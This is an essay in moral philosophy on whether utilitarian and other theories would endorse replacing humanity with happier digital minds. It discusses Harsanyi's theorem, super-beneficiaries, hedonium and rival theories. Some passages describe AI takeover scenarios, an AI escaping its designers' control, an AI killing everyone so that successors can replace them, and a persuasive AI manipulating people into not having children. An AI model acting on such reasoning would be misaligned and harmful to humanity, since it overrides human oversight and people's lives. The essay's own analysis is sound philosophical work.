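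The forum post objects that MacAskill and Mogensen never show that the asymmetry is strong enough. If your trip to the shop leads to benefits of 100 and harms of 30, and harms you cause count double, the total is 40, so the trip seems fine. This only partly answers the argument, because if you would have allowed the same benefits and harms by staying at home, the total for staying is higher, at 100 − 30 = 70. As the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains, causing benefits has no moral advantage over allowing them, while causing harms has a serious disadvantage. To defend the trip, a deontologist would have to add that we may sometimes do what we have less moral reason to do, which many deontologists already believe.

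The post has a better objection, about what it means to cause a harm. Suppose you cut off a driver who is on his way to rob a bank, and he arrives a few minutes late. Because of you, it is in some sense a different robbery, but you haven't harmed its victims. Likewise, the other drivers on the road to the supermarket would have had children anyway, and those children would have had accidents too.

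In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) limits the first principle instead. She explores the view that causing harm is worse than allowing it only if your action increases someone's risk of harm, judged in advance. Selling a gun to a violent man increases his wife's risk, but driving to the supermarket doesn't increase anyone's risk through its distant effects, because each person is as likely to gain from them as to lose. On this view, you may drive to the supermarket, but you still may not roll the dice if you know whom they would kill.

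MacAskill and Mogensen had considered a similar reply, and answered it with an example in which a town can buy an ambulance that won't brake for a pedestrian if stopping would cause more than one patient on board to die. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance lowers everyone's risk of dying. They think buying it would still be wrong, which suggests that lowering everyone's risk in advance doesn't make it acceptable to cause harm.

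The example is less convincing than they suppose. When the ambulance heads towards a particular pedestrian, her risk becomes very high, and the town has arranged in advance that nothing will stop the ambulance. No such moment arises after a trip to the supermarket, because nobody could tell that a crash two centuries later was connected with your milk. D'Alessandro also thinks Unruh's reply is the right one.

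Her reply is harder to apply to having children. Before a child exists, there is no level of risk to the child that the parents could increase. If that made it permissible to have the child, it would also seem to permit creating a child who was certain to live in agony, which is clearly wrong. A deontologist who escapes paralysis this way therefore still needs an answer to D'Alessandro's argument, such as denying that the harms in an ordinary life are large enough to make having a child wrong.

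MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another solution, which is to devote much of our lives to improving the distant future so that the expected benefits outweigh the harms. The forum post argues that this can't work if the argument's other premises are true, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes suffering on an enormous scale more likely, and those harms would count for more than the benefits.

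However this dispute turns out, the paralysis argument doesn't support killing off humanity. If driving to the supermarket is wrong because deaths might follow, then building a bomb is certainly wrong too.

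## Must a consistent utilitarian accept replacing humanity with happier beings?

A consistent total utilitarian must accept replacing humanity if that would produce the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, even after subtracting what everyone who dies would lose. But people can be consistent without being total utilitarians. The closest thing to a proof that they can't is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a sum much like the utilitarian one from conditions on rational preference.

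### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published the theorem in 1955. It concerns a fixed group of people, and it ranks lotteries by how good they are for each person and by how good they are overall. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions:

1. The ranking for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking satisfies them too.
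3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Economists call the last condition the Pareto principle. Harsanyi proved that a ranking that meets all three conditions must follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities. For two people:

U(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*), where both weights are positive

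Suppose Anna and Ben are planning a holiday together. Anna loves the beach, Ben loves cities, and both quite like the mountains:

| Holiday | Anna's utility | Ben's utility | Sum with equal weights | Sum with Anna counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| City | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mountains | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

Ranking holidays by how much the happier of Anna and Ben enjoys them would violate the Pareto principle. The beach and the city would each score 10 and the mountains only 6, so a coin toss between the beach and the city would rank above the mountains. But both would prefer the mountains, which are worth 6 to each of them, to the coin toss, which is worth 5. Harsanyi showed that every rule except a weighted sum violates at least one of the conditions in some cases.

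This result doesn't require the conditions to hold perfectly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a ranking only slightly violates the Pareto principle, it is still close to a weighted sum.

However, the conditions can be disputed. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) mentions fairness among the subjects of the long debate that followed, and cites the economist Peter Diamond. Suppose Anna and Ben both need the only available kidney. With equal weights, giving it to Anna, giving it to Ben and tossing a coin all have the same expected value. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both a chance. Anyone who agrees must deny that the overall ranking should satisfy the independence axiom, which they can do without contradicting themselves.

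### A sum of what?

According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), the economist Amartya Sen objected that neither this theorem nor a related one of Harsanyi's had much to do with utilitarianism proper. John Weymark later made the objection more precise. Harsanyi's utilities come from how risky prospects rank for a person, but utilitarians want to add up wellbeing, which might differ from those utilities.

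Suppose the beach gives Anna 100 units of wellbeing, the city gives Ben 100, and the mountains give each of them 36. Their utilities in the table are the square roots of these numbers, perhaps because caution is reasonable when gambling with one's own happiness. The mountains have the highest total utility, 12. But total wellbeing is 100 for the beach or the city and only 72 for the mountains, so a utilitarian would send them to a place that only one of them likes.

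Harsanyi couldn't see what the 100 was supposed to measure if it had nothing to do with choices under risk. Greaves thinks he had a point. She argues that before decision theory, words like "wellbeing" were vague about which scale they referred to, so utilitarianism was vague too, and Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise in the way he did. On this view, most of the dispute is about words. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepted that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but wasn't satisfied with the defence of Harsanyi that other philosophers had based on it. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) shows that utility in Harsanyi's sense coincides with a rival measure, but the proof needs a further axiom.

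If Greaves is right, Harsanyi's theorem gives a good reason to add up utilities. But it supports replacing humanity less than it might seem to, because these utilities have no common scale across minds. The theorem therefore can't show that an AI would be far happier than we are.

### From a sum to a replacement

The theorem also applies only to a fixed population. Suppose every living person would be better off living out their life than being replaced by successors. If the population consists only of those people, the Pareto principle requires the overall ranking to place their survival above replacement, whatever the weights, because every term in the sum is higher. A total utilitarian can avoid this result only by including the wellbeing of beings who don't exist yet.

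To get from Harsanyi's theorem to replacing humanity, someone has to add at least four things:

- Equal weights, so that a unit of wellbeing counts the same in a human and in an AI.
- A rule for comparing populations of different sizes.
- The factual claim that artificial minds can have wellbeing, and more of it than humans could have with the same resources.
- The claim that killing people isn't wrong in itself, so that only the resulting wellbeing matters.

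Harsanyi thought his theorem supported ordinary utilitarianism, but Greaves agrees with critics that it supports only a weighted version. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later form of the theorem. That version can't guarantee equal weights unless the scales of different people's utilities are already meaningful. Impartiality is an attractive reason to choose equal weights, but it's a moral principle we have to add to the theorem.

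The claim about killing also requires a further assumption. Greaves divides textbook utilitarianism into an account of wellbeing, a rule for adding it up, and the principle that we ought to do whatever has the best results. Harsanyi's theorem concerns only the rule for adding up wellbeing. Someone can therefore accept his sum as a measure of how well things go and still think it wrong to murder Ben to improve the total.

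### Total, average and critical-level views

Total utilitarians multiply the number of beings, *n*, by their average wellbeing, *w*. Average utilitarians care only about *w*. Critical-level utilitarians think a life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some fixed level, *c*, so they count the surplus:

Total: *n* × *w*

Average: *w*

Critical-level: *n* × (*w* − *c*)

Imagine that humanity could make way for either of two populations. The minds in one are happier than we are and ten times as numerous. The minds in the other have lives barely worth living, but there are a hundred times as many of them as there are of us. On this scale, 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it:

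| | Humanity | Happy successors | Drab successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population in billions | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wellbeing of each | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Total | 500 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Average | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Critical-level, with *c* = 20 | 300 | 6,000 | −10,000 |

All three views rank the happy successors above us. The total view ranks the drab successors highest, while the other two rank them lowest. Switching from the total to the average view would therefore protect humanity from being replaced by a vast number of drab minds, but not by minds that are better off than we are.

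Raising the critical level to 90 changes the results again. Humanity's value is then 10 × (50 − 90) = −400 and the happy successors' value is −1,000, so we should keep humanity rather than replace it. But an empty world, with a value of 0, is better than either.

The average view doesn't reliably favour humanity over the drab successors, because an average utilitarian has to include everyone who ever lives. Suppose that the roughly 100 billion people who have already died had an average wellbeing of 5. If humanity continues, the average over everyone is (500 + 500) ÷ 110, or about 9.1. If the drab successors replace us, it is (10,000 + 500) ÷ 1,100, or about 9.5. Including the dead is enough to make the average view favour the drab successors.

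*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves a general result of this kind. When there are enough lives that our choice can't affect, average utilitarianism ranks the options exactly as a critical-level view would, with the critical level set at the average wellbeing of those lives. In this example, it takes about 88 billion such lives. To decide whether humanity should be replaced, a consistent average utilitarian might therefore need to know how well off people were in the distant past, and possibly how well off animals such as dinosaurs were too.

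### Minds that are easy to make happy

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much happiness from resources that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that such beings could exist as computer programs. They call these beings "super-beneficiaries" because "monster" seems insulting.

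They describe several ways digital minds could get more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. Digital minds could be cheap to run and quick to copy. With enough hardware, they might think thousands of times faster than we do, and so fit thousands of years of experience into a single year. They could also have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as wanting there to be at least fourteen stars.

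Their pleasures might be more intense as well. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal can do it nearly as much good. There was therefore more selection pressure for our worst pains to be intense than for our greatest pleasures to be. An engineer wouldn't have to keep that imbalance, and might design a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the pain of the worst torture.

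It isn't clear that all of these count as ways of being better off. Few people would envy someone whose only wish was for fourteen stars to exist. But Shulman and Bostrom's argument requires only one of these routes to work. It also requires that digital minds can have wellbeing, and they assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious.

A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates two ideas. The paper's definition of a super-beneficiary is about one individual turning resources into its own wellbeing, but some of its reasons concern how many digital minds there could be. The difference doesn't matter to a total utilitarian, but it does matter to an average utilitarian, as the drab successors show, and to anyone who thinks a crowd's small pleasures can't outweigh one person's life.

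Shulman and Bostrom write that if super-beneficiaries already exist, then from a "simple utilitarian perspective" people should give them everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". They treat whether to create such beings as a separate question, because some people think morality is about making existing people happy and not about making more happy people. A total utilitarian rejects that distinction. IEET's essay on mass suicide suggests that failing to create a blissful superintelligence would resemble causing an extinction, because both would prevent an enormous amount of future happiness.

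### Bostrom's hedonium

In the hedonium example from Bostrom's 2014 book, an AI that follows hedonistic utilitarianism turns everything within reach into matter arranged for pleasure, and humanity dies. As Bostrom describes it, the AI might first build computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and use it to run minds in a state of euphoria. To save resources, it would leave out any mental abilities that pleasure doesn't require, so the minds might have no memories, curiosity or friends. Many utilitarians would object that these minds wouldn't be well off, because wellbeing includes more than pleasure. They can reject hedonium on these grounds and still be total utilitarians, but they would then have to consider whether wise, sociable and extremely happy machines should replace humanity.

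Bostrom didn't want humanity to die for the sake of hedonium. He suggested leaving the Milky Way for humans, animals and their descendants, and converting the rest into hedonium, which would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. Since this would be almost as good as converting everything, he thought someone who preferred this compromise could still place great weight on morality.

Häggström (2014) disagreed in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Both plans fill the other galaxies with hedonium, so the choice between them affects only the Milky Way. Häggström supposes that our galaxy could support 10<sup>24</sup> thriving beings under Bostrom's plan, or 10<sup>45</sup> even happier ones as hedonium. Choosing Bostrom's plan would then be worse, by utilitarian standards, than every crime in history. It would be odd to defend that choice by pointing to the pleasure in other galaxies,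 just as a murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that over 7 billion other people are still alive.

This seems right as a criticism of anyone who accepts hedonistic utilitarianism and claims that the preserve sacrifices almost nothing. But Bostrom openly chooses not to follow that theory in every case, and a person can consistently care a great deal about both pleasure and humanity. Häggström says he would prefer the preserve too.

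### One ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom propose a similar compromise, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. They think this could be nearly ideal for both sides. Digital minds might produce so much wealth that people would find a tiny share at least 90% as good as having everything.

To work out what the compromise costs a total utilitarian, let *T* be the greatest wellbeing that all the resources could produce, and suppose super-beneficiaries are *k* times as good as humans at turning resources into wellbeing. Giving humans 0.01% then loses:

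0.0001 × *T* × (1 − 1/*k*)

If *k* is 1,000, the loss is 0.00999% of *T*, so almost all of the human share counts as waste. That percentage is tiny, but if all the resources could support 10<sup>30</sup> happy lives, setting aside the human share would mean nearly 10<sup>26</sup> fewer of them, or over ten thousand trillion for each person alive today. A strict maximiser would have to avoid that loss if they could.

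A strict maximiser might still agree to share if refusing meant a fight. Suppose that without a deal the super-beneficiaries would get everything with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Refusing is then worth *pT* and sharing is worth about 0.9999*T*, so sharing is better if *p* is below 99.99%, meaning that humans have more than one chance in 10,000 of winning.

Once humans have no chance of winning, the maximiser has no further reason to keep the deal. Shulman and Bostrom recognise this, and say the harder problem is to stop either side from trampling the other afterwards. One of their suggestions is to create mostly digital minds that, unlike a strict maximiser, want to protect the arrangement.

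Shulman and Bostrom also appeal to moral uncertainty. Suppose someone is 90% confident in total utilitarianism and gives a 10% chance to a theory on which human extinction would be as bad as losing half of *T*. Reserving 0.01% for humans has an expected loss of about 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009% of *T* and an expected gain of 0.1 × 50 = 5% of *T*, so reserving it is clearly better. But the result depends on how we compare the stakes of different theories. If extinction were only as bad as losing a billionth of *T*, the same calculation would favour replacing everyone. Shulman and Bostrom think it more plausible that we should set something aside for humans, but they don't say this follows from utilitarianism.

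Super-beneficiaries might cause problems for non-utilitarians too. Suppose a government pays each of 8 billion people a basic income of $10,000 a year, and 792 billion digital minds then acquire an equal right to it. If the fund stays the same size, each payment falls to $100, which may be plenty for a digital mind but isn't enough to feed a human. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting how fast digital minds can reproduce. This needn't be unfair, since we would probably also limit human births if people could easily make a baby every few minutes. The problem is how to share resources, and solving it doesn't require giving up on human survival.

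### Utilitarians at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks argues in *Suicidal Compassion*, his September 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, that utilitarian reasoning could endanger humanity. He believes that a large fraction of the people developing AI are utilitarians or lean heavily that way, while most of the public rejects the theory. He allows that perhaps none of these developers would endorse human extinction, but he fears they would accept a risk of it rather than give up an enormous amount of AI wellbeing.

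For example, the public might vote to keep humans in charge of AIs. A utilitarian employee who thought AIs would run the world better might then release one that could take control. Hendrycks isn't reassured by the 0.01% reserve, because people can't control the future that precisely, and he thinks most utilitarians would choose the AIs over humanity if they had to pick one.

His argument about what total utilitarianism implies is sound if the gain in wellbeing is large enough. His evidence about what people at AI companies would do is weaker. He relies partly on estimates by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior and the universe would be better with them in our place. That is one person's guess, and someone could hold this view without being a utilitarian, since "morally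 superior" might mean kinder or wiser rather than happier. Critch estimates that another 5% think AIs will be fitter to survive and that we should accept this.

Hendrycks recommends that AIs follow something closer to common-sense morality, and offers a theory called Eigenism, which says we should give more weight to the wellbeing of those we are more closely connected to. The result is a weighted sum of wellbeing, which Harsanyi's theorem allows. In the earlier table, replacing humanity with the happy successors raises total wellbeing from 500 to 8,000. Someone who gives each unit of human wellbeing more than 16 times the weight of a unit of AI wellbeing would keep humanity, because 16 × 500 = 8,000.

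In a forum discussion of the essay, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, commenters object that Eigenism seems to permit sexism and racism if people feel closer to others of their own sex or race. One adds that, in the paper defending Eigenism, the family dog has about 75% as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined. Another argues that disliking a conclusion of impartial ethics doesn't show that it is wrong, since slave owners would also have disliked some of its conclusions. These are good reasons to doubt Eigenism, but they don't show that it's inconsistent. Its weights also protect humanity only up to a point, since a large enough gain for AIs would outweigh any fixed multiple.

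### What utilitarians can say in reply

The same discussion includes several reasons why a utilitarian might want humans to survive and stay in control. AIs might not be capable of wellbeing. They might be capable of it but miserable. And an AI that escaped its designers' control would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, which might do nothing for anybody's wellbeing, including its own. A universe full of paperclips and no feelings would be a disaster for a utilitarian. (Another commenter points out that an AI whose goal was its own happiness might achieve that very well while wiping us out.)

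Whether these doubts are enough depends on the numbers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the successors in the table would be happy, with a total of 8,000, a 20% chance that they would be equally miserable, and a 50% chance that they would feel nothing. The expected total from replacing humanity is:

0.3 × 8,000 − 0.2 × 8,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 800

This is still more than humanity's 500, so someone who had to decide today would replace us, even though the successors would probably not be happy. If happiness and misery were equally likely, the expected total would be 0 and humanity should stay.

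But nobody has to decide today. If people wait until they know what the successors would feel, they can replace humanity only in the cases where it would help, and the expected total rises to:

0.3 × 8,000 + 0.7 × 500 = 2,750

Extinction can't be undone, so a utilitarian who is unsure whether humanity's successors would be happy has a strong reason to keep humanity for now. This is a much better reply than simply doubting whether AIs can feel. But a total utilitarian who later became sure that the successors would be happy would no longer have a reason to wait.

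A utilitarian could also deny that humans must be replaced. If there are enough resources for everyone, making AIs happy needn't involve killing anybody. But this argument works only as long as human lives are as good a use of resources as the alternatives, which they aren't if *k* is 1,000.

### Is delaying AI a utilitarian idea?

Many effective altruists, people who try to use their money and careers to do as much good as possible, support delaying advanced AI to make it safer. They often argue on utilitarian grounds that the future could contain so many happy lives that even slightly reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than reaching that future a few years sooner.

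One critic within the movement replies that this argument suits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation, whereas AIs that killed everyone might build their own, and a utilitarian should count its wellbeing like any other. To prefer a human future, she would have to show that the AIs' lives would contain less wellbeing than ours. If she can't, the critic suspects that she really cares about preserving the human species, which isn't a utilitarian aim.

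The critic accepts that someone could construct a utilitarian argument for delay, and that argument may need weaker assumptions than the objection suggests. Suppose the future could last a billion years, and that delaying AI for ten years would reduce the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point. The delay loses about one hundred-millionth of the future's value. If a future run by AIs would be worth half as much as one guided by humans, the delay gains an expected 0.5% of that value, far more than it loses. It would be worthwhile as long as the AI-run future were more than one millionth less valuable than ours.

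Still, the argument depends on the AIs' future being worse. If we should expect it to be better, the same arithmetic counts against delay, and a consistent total utilitarian would have to accept that. Other people can oppose a takeover simply because it would kill everyone they know.

Concern for people alive today doesn't necessarily favour delaying advanced AI. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, a ten-year delay might result in close to 600 million more deaths, while reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. These figures depend entirely on how much AI would do for medicine and how much safer the delay would make it, but the choice that best protects humanity's survival can differ from the one that saves the most people alive now.

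### Successors or descendants?

Hendrycks uses "successionism" for the belief that AIs should replace humans. He applies the term to both utilitarians, who want more wellbeing, and accelerationists, who want more intelligence and energy use. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, whom he counts among the accelerationists, has said that human extinction would be OK if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Sutton's claim depends on what makes a universe good, which need not involve happiness.

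Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the label because it covers only some of the people who want something else to replace humanity. Successionists want AIs to take over as a new kind of being. Others want to become the new beings themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres thinks journalists who write only about successionists give readers the false impression that everyone else in Silicon Valley wants our species to continue.

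Many people care a lot about whether humans would be replaced or transformed. Someone who would hate to be replaced by a machine might happily become one if she thought she would survive the change. The difference matters much less to a total utilitarian, who counts wellbeing the same way whoever has it. Shulman and Bostrom think enhanced or uploaded humans could share some of the advantages of digital minds, but that transforming a human might take more resources than designing a happy mind from scratch. If so, a strict maximiser would choose the new mind.

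Torres also distinguishes people who want posthumans to replace us from people who want the two to coexist, and doubts that coexistence would last. Torres's worry is that once posthumans ran everything, we would be useless to them and would use up resources they wanted. That fear is reasonable, but usefulness isn't the only reason to protect someone. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people already pay to protect the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Posthumans with similar feelings might well do the same for us, but posthumans who were strict total utilitarians would consider whether the money could do more good elsewhere.

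## Which moral theories reject human extinction on the same facts?

Most theories that put limits on what people may do to one another forbid killing everyone, whatever the benefits. A believer in rights can accept that humans cause more suffering than they relieve, that our successors would be happier, and that we would die painlessly, and still think it would be wrong to kill us. These theories differ much more on whether it would matter if humanity chose to die out.

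Three cases show how the theories differ. In the killing case, an AI painlessly kills everyone in their sleep and leaves the Earth to other animals. In the dying-out case, everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last people die of old age. In the replacement case, the AI kills everyone so that happier minds can have the planet.

| Theory | Killing | Dying out | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
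| Rights theories | Wrong | Allowed | Wrong |
| Kant's ethics | Wrong | Disputed | Wrong |
| Contractualism | Wrong | Allowed | Wrong |
| Person-affecting views | Wrong, with some extra premises | Allowed | Wrong, with some extra premises |
| Views on which humanity itself is valuable | A loss beyond the deaths | A loss, though people may be entitled to choose it | A loss, unless the successors carry on what mattered |

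### Rights

Robert Nozick, who invented the utility monster, thought that rights are side constraints. He defended this view by pointing out that people lead separate lives. A woman who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to have less later, and she is the one who benefits. But when some members of a society are harmed for the greater benefit of others, no single being both suffers the harm and enjoys the benefit. If an AI kills a woman to make room for a happier mind, she gets nothing in return for her life.

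A rights theorist can therefore admit that the world would contain less suffering without us and still deny that this entitles anyone to kill us. People can waive their rights, so she might not object if everyone on Earth asked the AI to kill them. But infants can't consent, and killing everyone would violate the rights of any adult who refused.

A better objection appeals to the suffering that humans cause animals. Most rights theorists let people use force against an attacker to protect his victims. If animals have rights, perhaps humans are the attackers and the AI is defending the animals. However, people lose their protection only through their own actions, so this argument wouldn't justify killing babies, or a vegan who campaigns against slaughterhouses. Defensive force also has to be necessary. If a man is beating his dog, his neighbour may grab the stick but not kill the man's family.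 An AI powerful enough to kill everyone painlessly could presumably close the farms instead.

Dying out violates nobody's rights, since nobody has a right to demand that strangers have children. D'Alessandro points out that some libertarians go further and oppose having children, because they think it exploits infants. Other libertarians disagree, partly because they aren't sure that children fully own themselves. Adults keep their right to life on either view.

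### Dignity and price

Kant's formula of humanity requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. He used "humanity" roughly as Korsgaard does, to mean the capacity to act for reasons.

Kant's formula of humanity requires the AI in the replacement case to treat people as ends, and it can't do that while destroying them for a purpose they reject. The formula also forbids using people merely as a means, but it isn't obvious that the AI does this, because its victims are more like obstacles than tools.

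Kant also held that an equivalent can replace anything with a price, as one £10 note can replace another, but that a being with dignity has no equivalent. Even a thousand happier successors therefore wouldn't make up for a person's death. If the successors could reason, they would have dignity too, so it would be wrong to kill them to bring humans back.

Kantians disagree about whether humanity may let itself die out. Kant thought the duty not to commit suicide had no exceptions, so mass suicide would be wrong even if everybody agreed to it. That duty doesn't forbid remaining childless, and D'Alessandro cites one philosopher who finds considerable support for anti-natalism in Kant's writings. But Hans Jonas, who proposed a new imperative modelled on Kant's, thought we must never destroy the possibility of future human life. On his view, humanity has no right to choose its own end, even if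 each person may choose to have no children.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism bases right and wrong on what people can justify to one another. An act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a rule, contractualists compare the objections that individual people could make to it, without adding them together.

A woman of thirty can object to the rule "anyone may painlessly kill humanity if happier beings will follow" because she would lose fifty years of life. The happier beings can't make a comparable objection to a rule against the killing, because they would never exist if people followed it.

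Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause various psychological traumas.

She argues that contractualists can accept only the reasons against extinction that concern pain, death and trauma. Someone who will never exist can't object to anything, and neither can a civilisation, because it isn't a person. For a contractualist, killing everyone is therefore wrong for the same reason that any murder is wrong, and the loss of music and science doesn't make it worse.

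Contractualists would usually allow humanity to die out. A woman who would be miserable in a world without children could object to a rule that lets everyone else remain childless. But other women would have a much stronger objection to a rule that made them bear children for her sake.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reject the assumption that people who never exist can't have a claim to be brought into existence. They think nothing in contractualism rules out such claims. If they are right, a contractualist could object to dying out on behalf of everyone who would never exist as a result. But the happier successors would presumably have such claims too, so accepting these claims might make dying out harder to justify while making replacement easier to justify, though the woman of thirty would still have her objection.

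D'Alessandro doubts that a contractualist AI would be safe. It might be certain of its own moral principles, conclude from them that humans should stop existing, and dismiss anyone who disagreed as unreasonable. This is a real danger, but the AI would be misusing the theory. Contractualists test principles by asking whether people could reasonably reject them, and an AI that dismisses every objection as unreasonable hasn't applied that test.

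A more serious challenge comes from Seana Shiffrin and others, who argue that having a child imposes serious harms on someone who couldn't consent to them. Nobody can complain about not being created, so people might have a duty not to have children. Humanity would then be required, not just allowed, to die out. Killing people who want to go on living would still be wrong, because they don't consent to it either.

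What counts as voluntary extinction also matters. D'Alessandro imagines an extraordinarily persuasive AI that talks people out of having children, perhaps by convincing only a small group of leaders who then persuade or coerce everyone else. He compares this with suicides under social pressure, which can be tragedies even if they are voluntary in some sense. Contractualists don't object to honest argument, but it is hard to distinguish from manipulation when one side is so much more skilful.

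### Worse for whom?

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Never creating a happy successor isn't worse for that successor, so we have no reason to let it replace us. Jan Narveson, who defended a person-affecting kind of utilitarianism, concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going.

These views need extra premises to condemn the killing. One is that even a painless death harms the person who dies. Epicurus denied this, arguing that the dead no longer exist and so can't be harmed. Someone who agreed with him and held a person-affecting view would struggle to explain why killing everyone in their sleep is wrong.

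Another premise is that benefits to some can't outweigh the deaths of others. Narveson's theory adds up gains and losses among those who exist, and animals exist too. If animals would gain more from our deaths than we would lose, a person-affecting utilitarian who counts them would have to approve, but a believer in rights wouldn't.

There is also a problem about consistency. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, discusses the "Intuition of Neutrality", which is roughly the idea that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. The economist and philosopher John Broome objects that this neutrality is "greedy", meaning that it can swallow up real losses. His objection can be adapted to extinction with two people. Al is alive now, and Bea might be born later:

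| World | Al's wellbeing | Bea's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 50 | 10 |
| Birth | 30 | 40 |
| Killing | 30 | She never exists |

The argument goes like this:

1. Birth is better than Survival. The same two people exist in both, and Birth has a higher total and a more equal distribution.
2. Birth isn't better than Killing, because the only difference is that Birth adds Bea, and adding a happy person is neutral.
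3. If Survival were better than Killing, Birth would be better than Killing too, by transitivity.
4. So Survival isn't better than Killing.

Someone who shoots Al takes 20 units of wellbeing from him and benefits nobody. It's very hard to believe that this doesn't make the world worse.

A person-affecting theorist could reject the first step because Bea's gain might not make up for Al's loss of 20 units in Birth. Or she could ask who has a complaint about an action instead of ranking whole worlds. Al has a strong complaint against his killer, and Bea has none because she never exists. This is close to the contractualist's method, and it correctly implies that killing Al is wrong while still treating the creation of happy people as neutral.

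### If the world ended thirty days after you

These theories give little reason to object to humanity dying out, but many people would find it terribly sad. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) tries to explain why. He uses "afterlife" to mean other people going on living after we die. He asks us to imagine that we will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death.

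Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent to this just because they wouldn't live to see it. The asteroid would end all love, friendship and creativity, but also all torture, oppression and pain, and it isn't obvious whether the good outweighs the bad. Yet he thinks few people would "do the sums" before deciding whether to be dismayed. This suggests that we don't care only about getting the best results overall. If he's right, someone could learn that humans cause more suffering than they relieve and still not be inclined to welcome the asteroid.

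One could object that people have simply guessed that the good outweighs the bad, or that they think human life is so valuable that any world with it is better than any world without it. Scheffler finds both explanations implausible but doesn't argue against them. He also doesn't claim that everyone shares the attitudes he describes.

Our own projects give us a further reason for dismay. Scientists happily work on cures for cancer that they don't expect to see in their lifetimes. If they knew about the asteroid, many would probably lose interest, because a cure might come too late or help people for only a few weeks. The same goes for building railways, reforming governments and probably having children. Scheffler concludes that in some ways other people's survival matters more to us than our own, because we carry on with these projects even though we know we will die, but would probably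 lose interest if we knew that everyone else would die soon afterwards.

The asteroid kills people we love, which might explain most of the horror. *The Significance of Future Generations* (Altshuler 2020) discusses another of Scheffler's cases, where everyone lives a normal life but no new generation follows, which is very close to dying out by choice. If life in such a world would feel empty, the last generations would have good reason to regret even a free choice to die out. They might still find enough to live for in music, gardening and one another's company, so the argument doesn't prove that their lives would go badly.

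It is also unclear whether our successors have to be human. A cancer researcher needs future human patients, but a physicist might be delighted for an AI to finish her theory. Scheffler thinks people join traditions partly because they want successors who share their values and will look after what they care about. Machines that loved our songs and told our jokes might satisfy some of that wish, but the replacement case stipulates only that the successors would be happier.

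### Do these reasons collapse into utilitarian ones?

Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, sorts our reasons for wanting humanity to continue into four kinds:

- Love: many of us love humanity and would be distressed if it came to an end.
- Interest: many of our activities are worth less if nobody comes after us.
- Valuation: things we value, such as dancing and family celebrations, would disappear with us.
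- Reciprocity: future people depend on us for their existence, and we depend on them for some of the value of our lives.

In a review of the book, Greaves argues that this account is closer to utilitarianism than Scheffler thinks. Suppose quadrillions of future lives are at stake, and I want to protect them because believing in them makes me feel better while I do chores. She calls this attitude "somewhat grotesque", and Scheffler denies that he meant it. But then, she says, future generations must matter for some other reason, and the obvious one is that their lives would be good. Telling people that they love and value humanity also doesn't explain why they should.

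Greaves is right that describing an attachment doesn't justify it to someone who lacks it. Her suggestion that the attachment rests on broadly utilitarian facts is less convincing. If all that mattered was how good future lives would be, we should be pleased to hear that happier minds would replace humanity. But parents who love their daughter wouldn't swap her for a happier child. Scheffler discusses a similar complaint against people who are comforted that their friends will outlive them. He replies that they have made no error in reasoning and hold no false belief, and he could say the same about people who love humanity.

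### Keeping what we already have

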